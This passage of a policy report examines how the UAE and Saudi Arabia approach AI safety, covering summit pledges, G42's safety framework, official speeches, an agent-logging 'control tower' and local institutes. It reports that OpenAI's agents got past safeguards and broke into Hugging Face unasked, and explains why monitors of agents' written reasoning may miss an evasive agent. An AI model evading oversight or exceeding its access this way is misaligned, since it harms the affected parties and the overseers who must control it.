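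The Seoul statement comes closest to describing loss of control. In it, ministers expressed concern about both a model's capability to evade oversight and its propensity to do so. These can occur separately, since a model might be able to deceive its testers but show no tendency to try, or it might keep trying and fail. The methods the ministers listed were getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and replicating without human approval. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did something like getting round safeguards.

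The ministers also recognised that governments should promote credible outside testing of dangerous models developed in their own countries. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without extra safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, and its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul meetings before addressing other matters.

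### The pledges by G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

The day before the ministers met in Seoul, 16 companies and laboratories agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), both from Abu Dhabi, signed alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it measures the risks of its most advanced models and which risks it considers intolerable. In extreme cases, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

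Two organisations owned wholly or partly by the Abu Dhabi state made this promise to stop. Emirati readers could learn about it at the time, because The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024) quoted it. The headline emphasises that UAE developers had joined Google and Microsoft, much as the paper's 2023 report on Altman emphasised his compliment.

G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. Two nonprofits helped with it: METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and SaferAI, a French one that specialises in risk management. According to G42's summary, a model needs stronger protection if people could misuse it to help develop a biological weapon or if it makes automated cyberattacks possible.

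G42 then chooses from two scales of safeguards, each with four levels. The deployment scale limits what users can do with the model. At level 2, G42 monitors the model in real time, filters prompts and looks for unusual behaviour. At level 3, it also has its own testers attack the model and releases it in stages. The security scale protects against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Level 1 on this scale could allow G42 to publish the weights, while level 3 requires encryption and the approval of several people before anyone gets access. According to the launch announcement by G42 (2025), the company may add safeguards, change the model's behaviour or limit its deployment as it approaches a threshold. A governance board oversees all this, and G42 promised independent audits and annual transparency reports.

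Autonomous operation, the capability most relevant to loss of control, is only a "potential future addition" to G42's thresholds. The UAE government had accepted in Seoul that a model evading human oversight could be a severe risk, but nine months later the country's largest AI group had no threshold for it. If G42 were testing an agent like OpenAI's, the cyber threshold would probably apply, because the agent could carry out attacks. But G42's deployment safeguards are mostly meant to stop users from misusing the model, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. The search for unusual behaviour might catch such an agent if G42 also ran it during testing. The summary also doesn't specify when G42 would stop developing a model, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul pledge.

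METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The list includes G42 but not TII. When TII signed the pledge, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, called it a "firm believer" in trustworthy AI. TII has since moved towards smaller models, so it could reasonably argue, in a one-page statement, that it no longer builds anything to which the pledge applies.

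No Saudi company signed in Seoul. Humain, the obvious candidate, did not exist until 2025.

### Experts and United Nations bodies

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, now called the International AI Safety Report and chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Independent researchers write the text, and each participating country could nominate someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. For the early editions, Saudi Arabia nominated Fahad Albalawi of SDAIA, and the UAE nominated Marwan Alserkal of its Ministry of Cabinet Affairs. The report discusses loss of control at length, so at least one official in both governments has presumably read a careful account of it.

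Both nominees worked for the state, one at the body that promotes AI and the other on the prime minister's staff. Several other countries, including Singapore, also sent officials, but most of those countries have independent academics who discuss the report in public anyway. The Gulf nominees commented on the draft, but either would have needed a good reason to start a public argument about its findings.

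Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, and Latifa al-Abdulkarim, a member of Saudi Arabia's appointed Shura Council, sat on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which finished its work in September 2024. Members served in a personal capacity, but the UAE government counts Al Olama's seat as the country's own. The best-known unofficial meetings on extreme risk, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, have mainly brought together Chinese and Western scientists. No Gulf state was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, though there has since been a call for the UAE to set up its own institute.

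### The UAE's policy on international AI positions

The UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), published four months after Seoul, sets out what Emirati diplomats should want. It has five points on foreign policy:

1. Take an active part in forums that shape future standards.
2. Press for transparency and for checkpoints inside AI tools, so that governments can see whether developers follow ethical standards.
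3. Support international alliances to govern, secure and develop AI.
4. Support rules that hold nations accountable for AI tools meant to harm or destabilise other nations.
5. Use AI and joint research to promote peace and stability.

The checkpoints could let governments inspect an AI system and intervene before it did serious damage, but their stated purpose is to enforce ethical standards, and the government doesn't explain how they would work. The point about accountability covers states that attack each other with AI, but not an AI system that causes a disaster nobody intended.

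The policy also lists safety last among its six guiding principles, perhaps only because their initials spell ACCESS. To show its commitment to safety, the government cites its Cybersecurity Council and its membership of the Hiroshima Process friends' group. Through the Hiroshima Process, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI, which mentions models that make copies of themselves. But the policy never mentions Bletchley or Seoul, where the UAE had agreed to much stronger language. An official who wanted to promote the country's role in AI safety would surely have included the summits, so the drafters may have considered them a minor diplomatic matter.

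The UAE Government says the policy's objectives include strengthening the country's position as a global leader in AI and its status as a hub for innovation. It also expects to gain influence by promoting common guidelines. This is direct evidence that the UAE takes part in international talks on AI partly for the sake of standing, because the government gives that reason itself. Standing may not be the only reason, since a country that wanted safer AI would also need influence to get it.

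### "Nobody is going to slow down"

In October 2026, two senior Emirati officials discussed the dangers of AI on stage in the UAE. One was Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the president and secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the Abu Dhabi body that includes TII. He spoke to CNN's Becky Anderson at an AI exhibition in Abu Dhabi on 6 October, less than a month after Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower AI development.

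Al Bannai rejected that idea as unrealistic. "Nobody is going to slow down," he said in Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). Because he expected the race to continue, he wanted governments and independent bodies to test powerful models, especially before their use in critical systems. He argued that the organisation that builds a model should not be the only one to declare it safe. He also called for common benchmarks, standards that change with the technology, and closer scrutiny of an AI that runs a hospital or directs traffic than of one that writes emails.

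Amodei had also asked for outside evaluators, so the two men agreed on testing. But testing alone doesn't solve the problem Al Bannai described. If independent testers found that nobody could control a new model, someone would have to hold it back, and its developer would fall behind in a race where nobody waits. TII promised in Seoul to accept that setback in an extreme case. Al Bannai's forecast may be correct about America and China, but it doesn't fit well with his own institute's pledge.

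He also described the pace of AI as an outside force that the UAE must adapt to, although Abu Dhabi's investments in AI companies and data centres help to set that pace.

Al Bannai said that TII is developing AgentGuard, a layer of filters and "circuit breakers" meant to stop AI agents from doing things they shouldn't. He admitted that it would not catch every failure but thought it better than nothing. This was a rare public acknowledgment by a Gulf developer that agents may do things nobody asked them to do and that the available protection is incomplete.

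His argument for "sovereign AI" is also partly about safety. He said that a country that puts someone else's model into a robot without being able to inspect or change the weights can't know the model's limits or the rare situations in which it becomes dangerous. This is true, but having the weights doesn't tell a developer everything about a model. Researchers at the leading laboratories have complete access to their own and still can't fully explain what happens inside them.

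Anderson asked how checks and balances could work when the same government is investor, regulator, customer and builder. Al Bannai acknowledged the tension but said nobody could wait for a perfect formula. Khaleej Times wrote that the UAE's approach "inevitably raises questions" of this kind.

This exchange is the closest thing to a domestic debate in the Gulf coverage discussed so far. In Abu Dhabi, a presenter challenged a powerful official about who supervises the country's own AI, and a Dubai newspaper printed the challenge and the answer. It still falls short of a domestic debate because the presenter worked for an American network, which gave Emirati officials reason to be polite, and because the question was about conflicts of interest rather than whether a particular programme was too dangerous. Nobody in the report went on to ask who had tested Falcon.

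### An AI that "exits the sandbox"

Omar Al Olama spoke in Dubai on 14 October, at a meeting organised by the World Economic Forum and the Dubai government. His most urgent subject was weapons. According to The National, he said the United States, Russia and China needed to agree on whether AI may decide to kill. He said this was difficult because enemies don't trust each other. A country that signs a ban puts itself at a disadvantage if its adversary doesn't, as decades of attempts to limit nuclear weapons have shown. He wanted governments to set a firm deadline for global rules.

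The summits could not have produced the agreement Al Olama wanted. According to a footnote in the French text, the *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the Paris statement covers only civilian uses of AI, as earlier summits did. A ban would also affect the UAE. EDGE, an Abu Dhabi state company that Al Bannai used to run, makes drones and other unmanned weapons. In his speech Al Olama named the great powers, but neither report of it mentions EDGE.

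Al Olama then turned to AI agents in government and worried about "one breakthrough event where AI exits the sandbox and goes and harms people". A sandbox is a closed environment in which engineers run software so that it can't affect anything outside. Such an event would be a worse version of what OpenAI's agents had done in July. Earlier in the discussion, he had talked of the need to "minimise the catastrophic events". A Gulf minister therefore raised loss of control publicly in his own country.

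The UAE minister presented the damage from a harmful AI agent mainly as a loss of trust, which he called the country's true currency and which the government would take a long time to win back. Ministers everywhere worry about their reputation, and he has more to lose than most because surveys show high trust in AI in the UAE. But an agent that harmed people would be a disaster first for the people it harmed. In his account, the danger is a problem for the government to manage, and the public appears mainly as people whose confidence it must keep.

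### Half of federal services within two years

In Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026), Al Olama said the country's leaders want AI agents to deliver 50% of federal government services within two years. Officials mapped every service and judged that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. They excluded the other 30% because the risk of an error was higher than the government would accept. No agent may make a decision that could affect someone's livelihood, "especially at this point, because we don’t know the true capabilities of technology".

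Few governments have described such limits so concretely, but the target leaves less room for further exclusions than it seems to. If both percentages count services in the same way, agents would have to handle five of every seven suitable services by late 2028. If officials learned from early failures and decided that another quarter of all services were too risky, only 45% would remain, and the government would miss its target even if it automated all of them. A civil servant who argued for excluding another service would therefore be making her superiors' goal harder to reach.

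The rule about livelihoods will also be hard to apply. Al Olama gave passport renewal as an example of a low-risk task, which it is for most citizens. But a delayed permit can threaten a foreign resident's job, and the country has many foreign residents, so a large share of routine paperwork affects somebody's livelihood. Officials could let an agent approve simple applications and send every refusal to a human, but delays would still do harm.

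The government's main safeguard is what Al Olama called an agentic control tower. Every AI agent in the federal government has to connect to it, and it records each agent's actions and "thoughts", presumably the working notes that a model writes before it acts. Other agents and human staff audit them continuously. He suggested that this was his first public mention of the tower.

Such a system should be good at catching ordinary mistakes. If an agent starts rejecting valid applications, the log will show when the errors began and how many people they affected, and staff can reverse the decisions. It would be less reliable against an agent that evades oversight, the danger that the UAE recognised in Seoul. A language model's written reasoning doesn't always match what drives its behaviour. Agents that audit other agents may share their blind spots, particularly if both run on the same model.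 The tower also records only what agents do through the channels it monitors, whereas OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw in an outside supplier's software.

The newspapers don't report whether anyone at the tower can stop an agent immediately, or what happens to a service when someone does. The Okaz columnist wanted every institution to know how it would manage for a month without AI, and would probably ask these two questions first.

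Al Olama's openness could both help a local critic and put her at risk. The engineer imagined earlier, who thinks AI agents in government are unsafe, can quote a minister who fears the same thing and present her article as a contribution to his work. But he has also announced that the agents are under continuous audit. If she wrote that the audits were failing, she would be contradicting an official announcement, which can be punished under Article 52 of the cybercrime law.

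### What officials tell residents

Neither man hid the risks from audiences at home. Al Olama has also been fairly consistent. In 2023, when Altman was in Abu Dhabi, Al Olama was already comparing the oversight AI needs to the monitoring of nuclear arms.

Officials speak differently to international audiences and to residents. Both October speeches took place at international events, one with an American broadcaster and the other with the World Economic Forum, and the two Emirati papers reported them in English. The government's messages to residents are mostly about learning to use AI. Every resident gets a text message with a first prompt to try on the government's AI Day, 29 October each year. A scheme to train a million "super prompters" was due to finish the same month, and every federal employee must complete AI training by August 2027. In December 2025 the Friday sermon had called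 AI a blessing.

Al Olama said that fear comes from not understanding a technology. That is often true, and someone who has used a chatbot for a month may well worry less about it. But his own fear of an agent leaving its sandbox comes from understanding agents quite well, and Coxon and Hubinger are also well trained.

Some commitments from the summits have had little effect in the Gulf. At Bletchley the signatories agreed that civil society and academia had to work with governments on safety, and in Seoul they planned to involve both in setting thresholds. The UAE's own policy also calls for open dialogue with civil organisations. But the country has hardly any independent campaign groups, so the government can invite only companies, universities it funds and foreign experts.

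### How the state news agency reported the signatures

Aletihad (2025), the English sister paper of Al Ittihad, published WAM's report on the Paris summit. The report described a shared vision of ethical and inclusive AI and noted that the United States and Britain had not signed. A year later, Aletihad's *AI Impact Summit 2026 adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2026) carried WAM's report that the declaration reflected a broad consensus on using AI for economic growth and social good. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) named the UAE alongside the United States and China in its opening sentence and listed the declaration's themes.

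These reports sound promotional but are accurate, because the Paris and New Delhi texts contained no alarming language to leave out. WAM's coverage of Bletchley and Seoul would better show whether it omits such language, since those summits' texts included passages on catastrophic harm and on AI evading human oversight. At the time, The National's *Bletchley Park AI summit* (2023) did tell readers about the subject, describing the hoped-for statement as the first globally agreed response to the risks of AI and listing the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the governments attending.

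Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025), a WAM item, reports that the framework reinforced G42's commitment to the Bletchley Declaration. Only governments endorsed that declaration, so G42 had no such commitment to reinforce. The error is harmless, but it shows how easily official news merges the company's promises with the country's. A reader would have trouble learning from the item that G42 and the government had made separate promises, or that either could be held to them.

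### Standing, chips or real concern

A sceptic would say that Gulf governments sign these texts because signing demands little of them and brings rewards. The most commonly cited reward is access to American chips. Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to much of the Middle East, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so both countries had a strong motive to appear responsible.

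The later history of chip exports doesn't support this very well. American officials mainly feared that the chips, or models trained on them, would reach China. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, on security and reporting conditions. G42 had signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework. Humain had done neither and received the same allowance, so the pledges can't have been a condition. The UAE also signed the Paris summit's declaration, which the United States refused to sign. G42's rules against the theft of model weights may have reassured American officials, but the framework didn't need to mention biological weapons to do that.

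The UAE's desire for standing better explains why it signed. Leadership is a stated aim of its policy, and it signed all four summit texts, whatever their subject. The timing of one signature also supports this explanation. According to the French foreign ministry, the UAE's president was in Paris on 6 February 2025 for the signing of an agreement to build a 1-gigawatt AI campus in France. Five days later, the UAE signed France's summit statement. Refusing would have been rude to a new business partner. G42 published its framework on the day of the president's visit, but the deadline agreed in Seoul explains that date well enough.

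A desire for international standing doesn't explain the measures that no foreign government asked for. Emirati officials excluded 30% of federal services from automation and built a logging system that they apparently didn't mention in public until October 2026. A government interested only in its image would have advertised the system as soon as it existed. These measures also serve ordinary administrative purposes, such as checking whether AI agents are worth their cost, so they don't prove that anyone in the cabinet worries about human extinction. They suggest that officials take the misbehaviour of agents seriously and want to deal with it inside the state.

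The UAE probably both seeks influence abroad and worries about its own agents. These motives don't conflict, and a government can have both without seeing a need for public argument about either. Much less is known about Saudi Arabia. It signed three of the texts, sent an SDAIA official to the expert panel and wrote "loss of human control" into a risk framework, but none of this required much of it, and no Saudi official is known to have spoken as Al Olama did.

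## The proposal for a UAE AI safety institute and other local voices

The UAE's ministers and state advisers have promised to watch AI agents closely, but they have not proposed an independent body to do it. The Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG), a government school in Dubai that teaches and researches public policy, came close in July 2025, when it published a brief arguing that the country needs its own AI safety institute.

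An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. The idea came out of the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). Until then, companies had usually just briefed officials on the risks of frontier models, but at Bletchley the participating companies agreed to independent testing. Britain and the United States both set up institutes, but by the time MBRSG made its proposal they had dropped "safety" from the names, which became the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

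### What the school proposed

MBRSG's *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025) argues that the UAE has made great progress in developing and deploying AI but has not turned this into global leadership in AI security, which it calls a critical gap. The proposed institute would close this gap through security research, verification mechanisms and coordination with other countries.

The school's summary of the brief doesn't assign the institute to a ministry or specify whether the institute could delay a model's release or publish its findings. Britain's institute is part of a government department and can't block a release, so its influence depends heavily on what it publishes. An Emirati institute that reported only to the cabinet could still make AI safer, but it wouldn't give the public anything to debate.

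The summary doesn't mention loss of control or extinction either. The risks it lists are that American technology might be diverted, that the UAE's investments need protection, and that governance might fall behind as frontier models improve. The concern about diversion comes from a 2025 agreement in which, according to MBRSG, the UAE and the United States planned to invest $150 billion in AI infrastructure and the UAE accepted binding security commitments. Those commitments are meant to keep advanced chips away from third parties. An institute could help enforce them without testing whether a model deceives its operators.

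The school consistently presents safety as a national advantage. Abu Dhabi's planned data centres could serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles, and the institute would also make the country a hub for safety standards. The school says the institute could build on the country's record in cybersecurity, its position as a trusted partner of competing AI powers, and the size of the state's investments through MGX and G42.

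The investments are the most interesting of these because testers need access to models, and foreign institutes mostly rely on companies' goodwill for it. MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so Abu Dhabi could ask for access as an investor. But a state that had invested billions in a company would lose money if its own testers found that company's best model too dangerous to release. The institute would also have to test G42's models, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX. Becky Anderson later raised a similar objection with Faisal Al Bannai on stage, and his answer would not be good enough for a safety institute.

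In one sentence of the summary, MBRSG comes close to criticising the state, warning that the window for governance "that keep[s] pace with infrastructure growth is closing rapidly". It concludes that the UAE should build an institute alongside the infrastructure, a proposal that ministers don't have to read as an attack. The same warning could also support building more slowly until the UAE can supervise what it builds.

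### A testing laboratory, but no institute

Some websites describe a UAE AI safety institute as if it already existed. No official announcement confirms this.

The nearest thing to an AI safety institute in the UAE is a laboratory that the country's Cyber Security Council announced on 4 May 2026 with the American company Cisco and Open Innovation AI. According to WAM's *UAE Cyber Security Council, Cisco, Open Innovation AI establish national AI test* (2026), the National AI Test and Validation Lab checks models, agents and applications for government bodies and companies. It tests for weaknesses such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads. The tests also cover data leaks, tampering with a model's weights, and the risks of letting agents use software tools. Systems that pass get a national certification mark. WAM's Arabic report adds that the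 lab had already begun work, and that developers can have a system checked before putting it on the market.

The tests of agents' tool use are relevant to loss of control, since an agent would need tools to do harm outside its test environment. But the announced list doesn't include tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Governments created safety institutes to study questions like these.

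The lab's planned scale also suggests that it will do a different job. The head of Open Innovation AI expects it to analyse tens to hundreds of thousands of agents a year, though the Arabic report gives only tens of thousands. At 100,000 a year, the lab would analyse about 274 a day, nearly all with automated checks. Such checks are a sensible way to find common faults in office software, but they can't replace weeks of work by specialists trying to discover what one very capable model might do.

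Pre-market certification might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face either, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was still testing them. At that stage, containing them would have been up to the developer rather than the certifier.

Other new bodies have different purposes. According to Zawya, the planned authority for data and AI is part of an effort to make government more efficient, agile and proactive. Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute and WEF announce Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies at Davos* describes a centre that will pursue research breakthroughs and advance global policy on new technologies. Either could take on safety testing later. Khaleej Times reported that Al Bannai was still calling for independent testing in October 2026, five months after the lab's launch.

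### Safety that nobody can own

Fadi Salem, who directs policy research at MBRSG, had already helped to make a less nationalistic case. He and 15 co-authors wrote *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), which the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published in March 2025. They drew on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether the idea of a public good helps in governing advanced AI. Salem was the only author at a Gulf institution, and most of the others worked in Britain, China, France or the United States.

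Preventing an AI catastrophe closely fits economists' definition of a public good, because people can benefit without paying for it and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. If a laboratory in Abu Dhabi discovered how to keep powerful agents under control and published the method, people in Peru would be safer too. But Peru has little reason to share the cost, and Abu Dhabi may decide that the cost isn't worth paying alone. Every country can reason this way, so together they spend too little.

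This makes the brief's appeal to national advantage easier to defend. Few governments will pay for everyone's safety out of generosity, but one might do so if it also gained standing, access to chips and protection for its investments. But such a government will favour safety work that brings those rewards. For example, guarding chips pleases Washington directly, while the UAE would get only a small part of the benefit from research on controlling a future superintelligence, because that research helps people everywhere.

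Salem's position gives him some protection and some distance from the state. *The Artificial Intelligence SMEs Ecosystem in the UAE*, a report on small businesses by Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem, includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the school or of Google's charitable arm, which funded it. Such disclaimers are common at universities, but one could be especially useful in Dubai because it lets a researcher make a proposal without committing the school, which is named after the ruler.

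### Three days of superintelligence in Abu Dhabi

New York University Abu Dhabi (NYUAD) hosted the Summit 333 for AI Safety from 9 to 11 November 2025, with MBZUAI as co-host on the last day. Visit Abu Dhabi's *SUMMIT 333*, a listing on the emirate's tourism site, advertised the event as examining how humanity can navigate "the rise of superintelligent AI", so the emirate is evidently willing to promote the subject to visitors.

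Few residents could have attended. The organiser, a group called Earth05, describes the event in *SUMMIT 333 AI Safety* as an invitation-only gathering for influential people in AI, policy, science and family offices, which manage the money of very rich families. In *Request To Attend*, Earth05 limited it to 500 "global leaders". Newspaper readers could still learn about it from Ibrahim's (2025) English-language article in Aletihad, *Summit 333 in Abu Dhabi highlights need for AI literacy, clearer safeguards*.

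In a keynote speech, Saeed Aldhaheri, the Emirati director of the University of Dubai's Centre for Future Studies, warned that countries rushing AI into schools, hospitals and government services could reproduce bias, weaken accountability and spread falsehoods. He said that people, not AI, would shape society, and that governments should build ethics into the technology before it reaches a new tipping point. He also credited the UAE with making responsible AI a national priority, citing its AI strategy and a seal for certified systems.

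The UAE could fairly be described as hurrying AI into government, since it now wants agents to handle half of its federal services. But Aldhaheri spoke of nations in general and offered his own country as an example of doing it responsibly. Ibrahim's account of the speech doesn't mention extinction or machines that people can't stop. Aldhaheri used much the same language two months later at a children's competition in Dubai. GIE's *Safe AI Cup, Dubai, United Arab Emirates* quotes him, this time as president of a robotics society, saying that the event directly supported the national AI strategy.

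Lia Lungu, a governance consultant who works with family offices, was much blunter. She urged world leaders to "slow down" to leave time to rethink how they govern AI, not to stop innovation. She said societies might deploy self-improving systems before anyone understands where they are heading. She also thought most of the technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, already existed. Aletihad, a state-aligned paper, put her advice in a subheading about slowing down before it is too late.

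Lungu also considers complete alignment between AI and human values mathematically impossible. Some claims of this kind rest on a theorem that no single method can determine, for every possible computer program, whether the program will behave in a certain way. But engineers only need to check the particular program they are building, and they can design it to make that possible, as they do with flight-control software. Nobody yet knows how to do this for a large language model, which is a strong reason for caution but doesn't prove that complete alignment is impossible.

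Another speaker, the engineer Shadab Hussain, replied that "the race will not slow down" but wanted countries to build national and regional safeguards anyway. Al Bannai said almost exactly the same thing about the race eleven months later. Naiyarah Hussain of the nonprofit AI Safety Asia offered a plan for building such safeguards, starting with AI education and certification and moving on to risk management and security. The plan included hiring people to attack systems to find weaknesses, and writing policies for the risks that arise when several agents interact, which is the kind of risk that became real at Hugging Face the next summer.

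One Emirati newspaper article included a call to slow down, an objection and a practical alternative. The speakers disagreed about the global AI race, but nobody in the article asked whether Abu Dhabi should slow its own data-centre campus.

The follow-up focused more on business. SUMMIT 333's *AIM S333 Sovereign AI & Safety Pavilion* is an invitation to an event in Dubai on foreign investment, national AI strategies and the water and energy that AI needs. The event was scheduled for 7 to 9 September 2026, and Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on the second of those days.

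### Students and monthly meetings

The student group EA NYU Abu Dhabi has written *Technical AI Safety in the United Arab Emirates*, an introduction to the technical side of AI safety that also gives careers advice. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and often ranks AI catastrophe among the world's most important problems. The students posted a short version on the movement's English-language forum, leaving out the chapters on why AI safety matters because readers there had heard the argument many times.

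Careers advice is an understandable response to the risk in a country where campaigning is difficult, but it may take concerned people out of the local debate. Most jobs in technical AI safety are in America and Britain, so a student who follows the advice successfully has a good chance of leaving.

People who stay can join AI Safety UAE, a community for professionals, researchers and policymakers who work on AI safety or are seriously committed to it. It meets monthly in Dubai at Coders HQ, a government initiative for programmers, and covers both governance and technical alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The organisers promise "high-trust conversations" in person. An engineer at a state company can discuss a worry there that she could not safely publish online. The meetings also show that the authorities don't object to people gathering to discuss AI safety.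 But conversations that depend on trust among specialists are almost the opposite of public debate, and the group doesn't present itself as a campaign.

### The university president who doubts the danger

MBZUAI, the state's AI university, does some safety research. It is the research partner of a foundation that G42 and Microsoft launched in February 2025, and one of the foundation's first tasks was to develop methods for AI safety, according to Gulf Today's *G42 Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation in the Middle East* (2025). Researchers at the university have also tested how chatbots answer thousands of harmful or sensitive questions in Arabic. They judged the answers from both a government and an opposition point of view, which was a bold choice for a state institution, but they were studying the danger of a chatbot saying the wrong thing, not of one escaping human control.

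The university's president, Eric Xing, has publicly rejected the idea of extinction by AI. His essay *The RenAIssance* (Xing, 2023), written in English for the World Economic Forum, compares people who fear it to someone who sees a bicycle go faster with training, a motor and lighter materials, and concludes that it will eventually fly. He says they assume that chatbots will leap to AGI, then to superintelligence, and then turn on humanity with the power to destroy it. He thinks each jump would need a scientific breakthrough that is probably impossible, and that limits on energy and hardware end every growth curve.

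Xing's reasoning about the jumps is sound, because all of them must happen for the story to come true, but how reassuring it is depends on the odds, and he gives no figures. If each of the three had a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a 1 in 1,000 chance. If each had a 47% chance, the total would be slightly over 10%, which is Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next decade. Xing also makes the sequence harder than necessary by including consciousness and emotional intelligence, which Geoffrey Hinton's account of an agent that avoids being switched off doesn't require.

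Xing also argues that AI works mainly in the digital world, so people have many chances to check it before it affects anything physical. Xing adds that bad management, not technology, caused disasters such as Chernobyl, and that the push for regulation mostly helps large companies, which can afford to comply, against start-ups and open-source developers.

The July 2026 break-in weakened the argument about checks, since OpenAI's agents got past them and into another company without anyone's permission. Chernobyl can also support the opposite conclusion, because if organisations manage dangerous technology badly, they could do more harm with a more powerful one. His suspicion of large companies has held up better, and critics of Dario Amodei's essay repeated it in 2026.

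Xing wrote the essay eleven days after the UAE signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in it he accused AI "doomers" of "panicking publics and governments as recently seen at Bletchley". The head of a state university was ridiculing a fear that his own government had just taken seriously in writing, and he kept his post. In 2026, Abu Dhabi's crown prince attended the university's graduation ceremony. A month before the essay, Xing had made a milder version of the case to Abu Dhabi officials, asking for an "evidence-based" view of AI's effects, according to MBZUAI's *In a wide-ranging discussion with Abu Dhabi’s Department of Community Development* (2023).

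He has a stake in the answer because MBZUAI develops K2, a language model that can run AI agents, and strict rules for frontier models could hold it back. In The National's *From digital twins to frontier language models* (2026), he placed the UAE in "the first league of AI producers". But many researchers with no commercial stake share his doubts, so his own stake is no reason to dismiss them.

In Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE university building AI beyond chatbots* (2026), he says that chatbots have only "book intelligence" and ranks three kinds above it: physical intelligence, agentic intelligence and the ability to discover new things about nature. MBZUAI is working on these. In 2023 he was reassured that certain breakthroughs had not been made, but by 2026 his university was trying to make some of them. He could still believe that the results will be safe, but he can no longer rely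 on them being out of reach.

He also told the newspaper that he was attracted to Abu Dhabi because the public and the leadership in the UAE appreciate the work, while elsewhere culture, politics and old habits stop people from carrying out their ideas. The lack of public argument is one of the country's advantages for a scientist who wants to work quickly.

Another Abu Dhabi institution, the think tank TRENDS Research, disagrees with him about the danger. Its April 2026 paper, *Risks from Advanced AI and How to Govern Them*, finds little sign that progress is slowing and notes that technical obstacles have been easier to overcome than experts had expected. Among the risks it lists is "the potential erosion of human control over increasingly autonomous systems". It recommends binding treaties and national rules with thresholds and banned uses, which go considerably further than the charters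 and principles that Gulf governments have issued. The paper costs 10 dirhams, less than $3. Xing and TRENDS Research could have publicly debated whether AI will keep improving, but there is no sign that either has answered the other.

### Few counterparts in the other states

In August 2026 the Saudi cabinet approved a statute for the UNESCO-backed AI ethics centre in Riyadh. SDAIA's president said his authority was working closely with the centre, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026). The centre could study loss of control over AI, but it is unlikely to challenge SDAIA when the two work so closely.

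There is no known public proposal for a safety institute from Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait, and no local safety group there has become as visible as those in the UAE. The difference may be due more to who works in each country than to its laws. Abu Dhabi and Dubai have an American university campus, a specialised AI university and a very large population of foreign engineers, some of whom were already interested in AI safety when they arrived. Qatar also has American university campuses but started its national AI company much later, and Kuwait has few AI engineers.

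An open letter in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. People in all six Gulf states could have signed it. Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports more than 800 signatories, including Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry, but names nobody from the Gulf. It names only a few of the signatories, so a less famous Gulf academic may have signed.

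The letter would be awkward for a prominent Emirati to sign. MGX had invested in OpenAI and xAI, which were trying to build superintelligence, though the UAE's own companies were not close to it. The demand for public support is also political, because a signatory would be claiming that ordinary people should have a veto over a technology in a country where they have none over the government's other plans.

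### Who can speak, and about what

The table sets out how the main voices in the UAE differ.

| Voice | Position | Language and audience | Loss of control | Attitude to official plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBRSG brief | Government school | English; policymakers | Not in the school's summary | Add an institute |
| Salem, with Blomquist and colleagues | Research director at MBRSG | English; international experts | Challenges of advanced AI in general | Cooperate across borders |
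| Aldhaheri | University centre director | Reported in English; invited guests | Not in the reported speech | Praises the national strategy |
| Lungu | Private consultant | Reported in English; invited guests | Self-improving systems | Asks world leaders to slow down |
| TRENDS Research | Abu Dhabi think tank | English; policy readers | Named as a risk | Add binding rules |
| Xing | President of a state university | English; business and policy readers | Rejects extinction claims | Build more, regulate less |

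Almost all of these local figures have the backing of an institution. That may protect them, but it is also how they became known, since conferences invite people with titles and journalists quote them. A private resident with the same opinions might be just as safe but remain unknown.

MBRSG's choice of English for this brief may have had nothing to do with censorship. English is the working language of AI research and of most offices in Dubai, so it would be the natural choice for an expert audience. Still, the school has published other research in Arabic, including a study of social media and women. WAM's announcement of the testing lab was available in Arabic, but the school's argument for something more ambitious was not.

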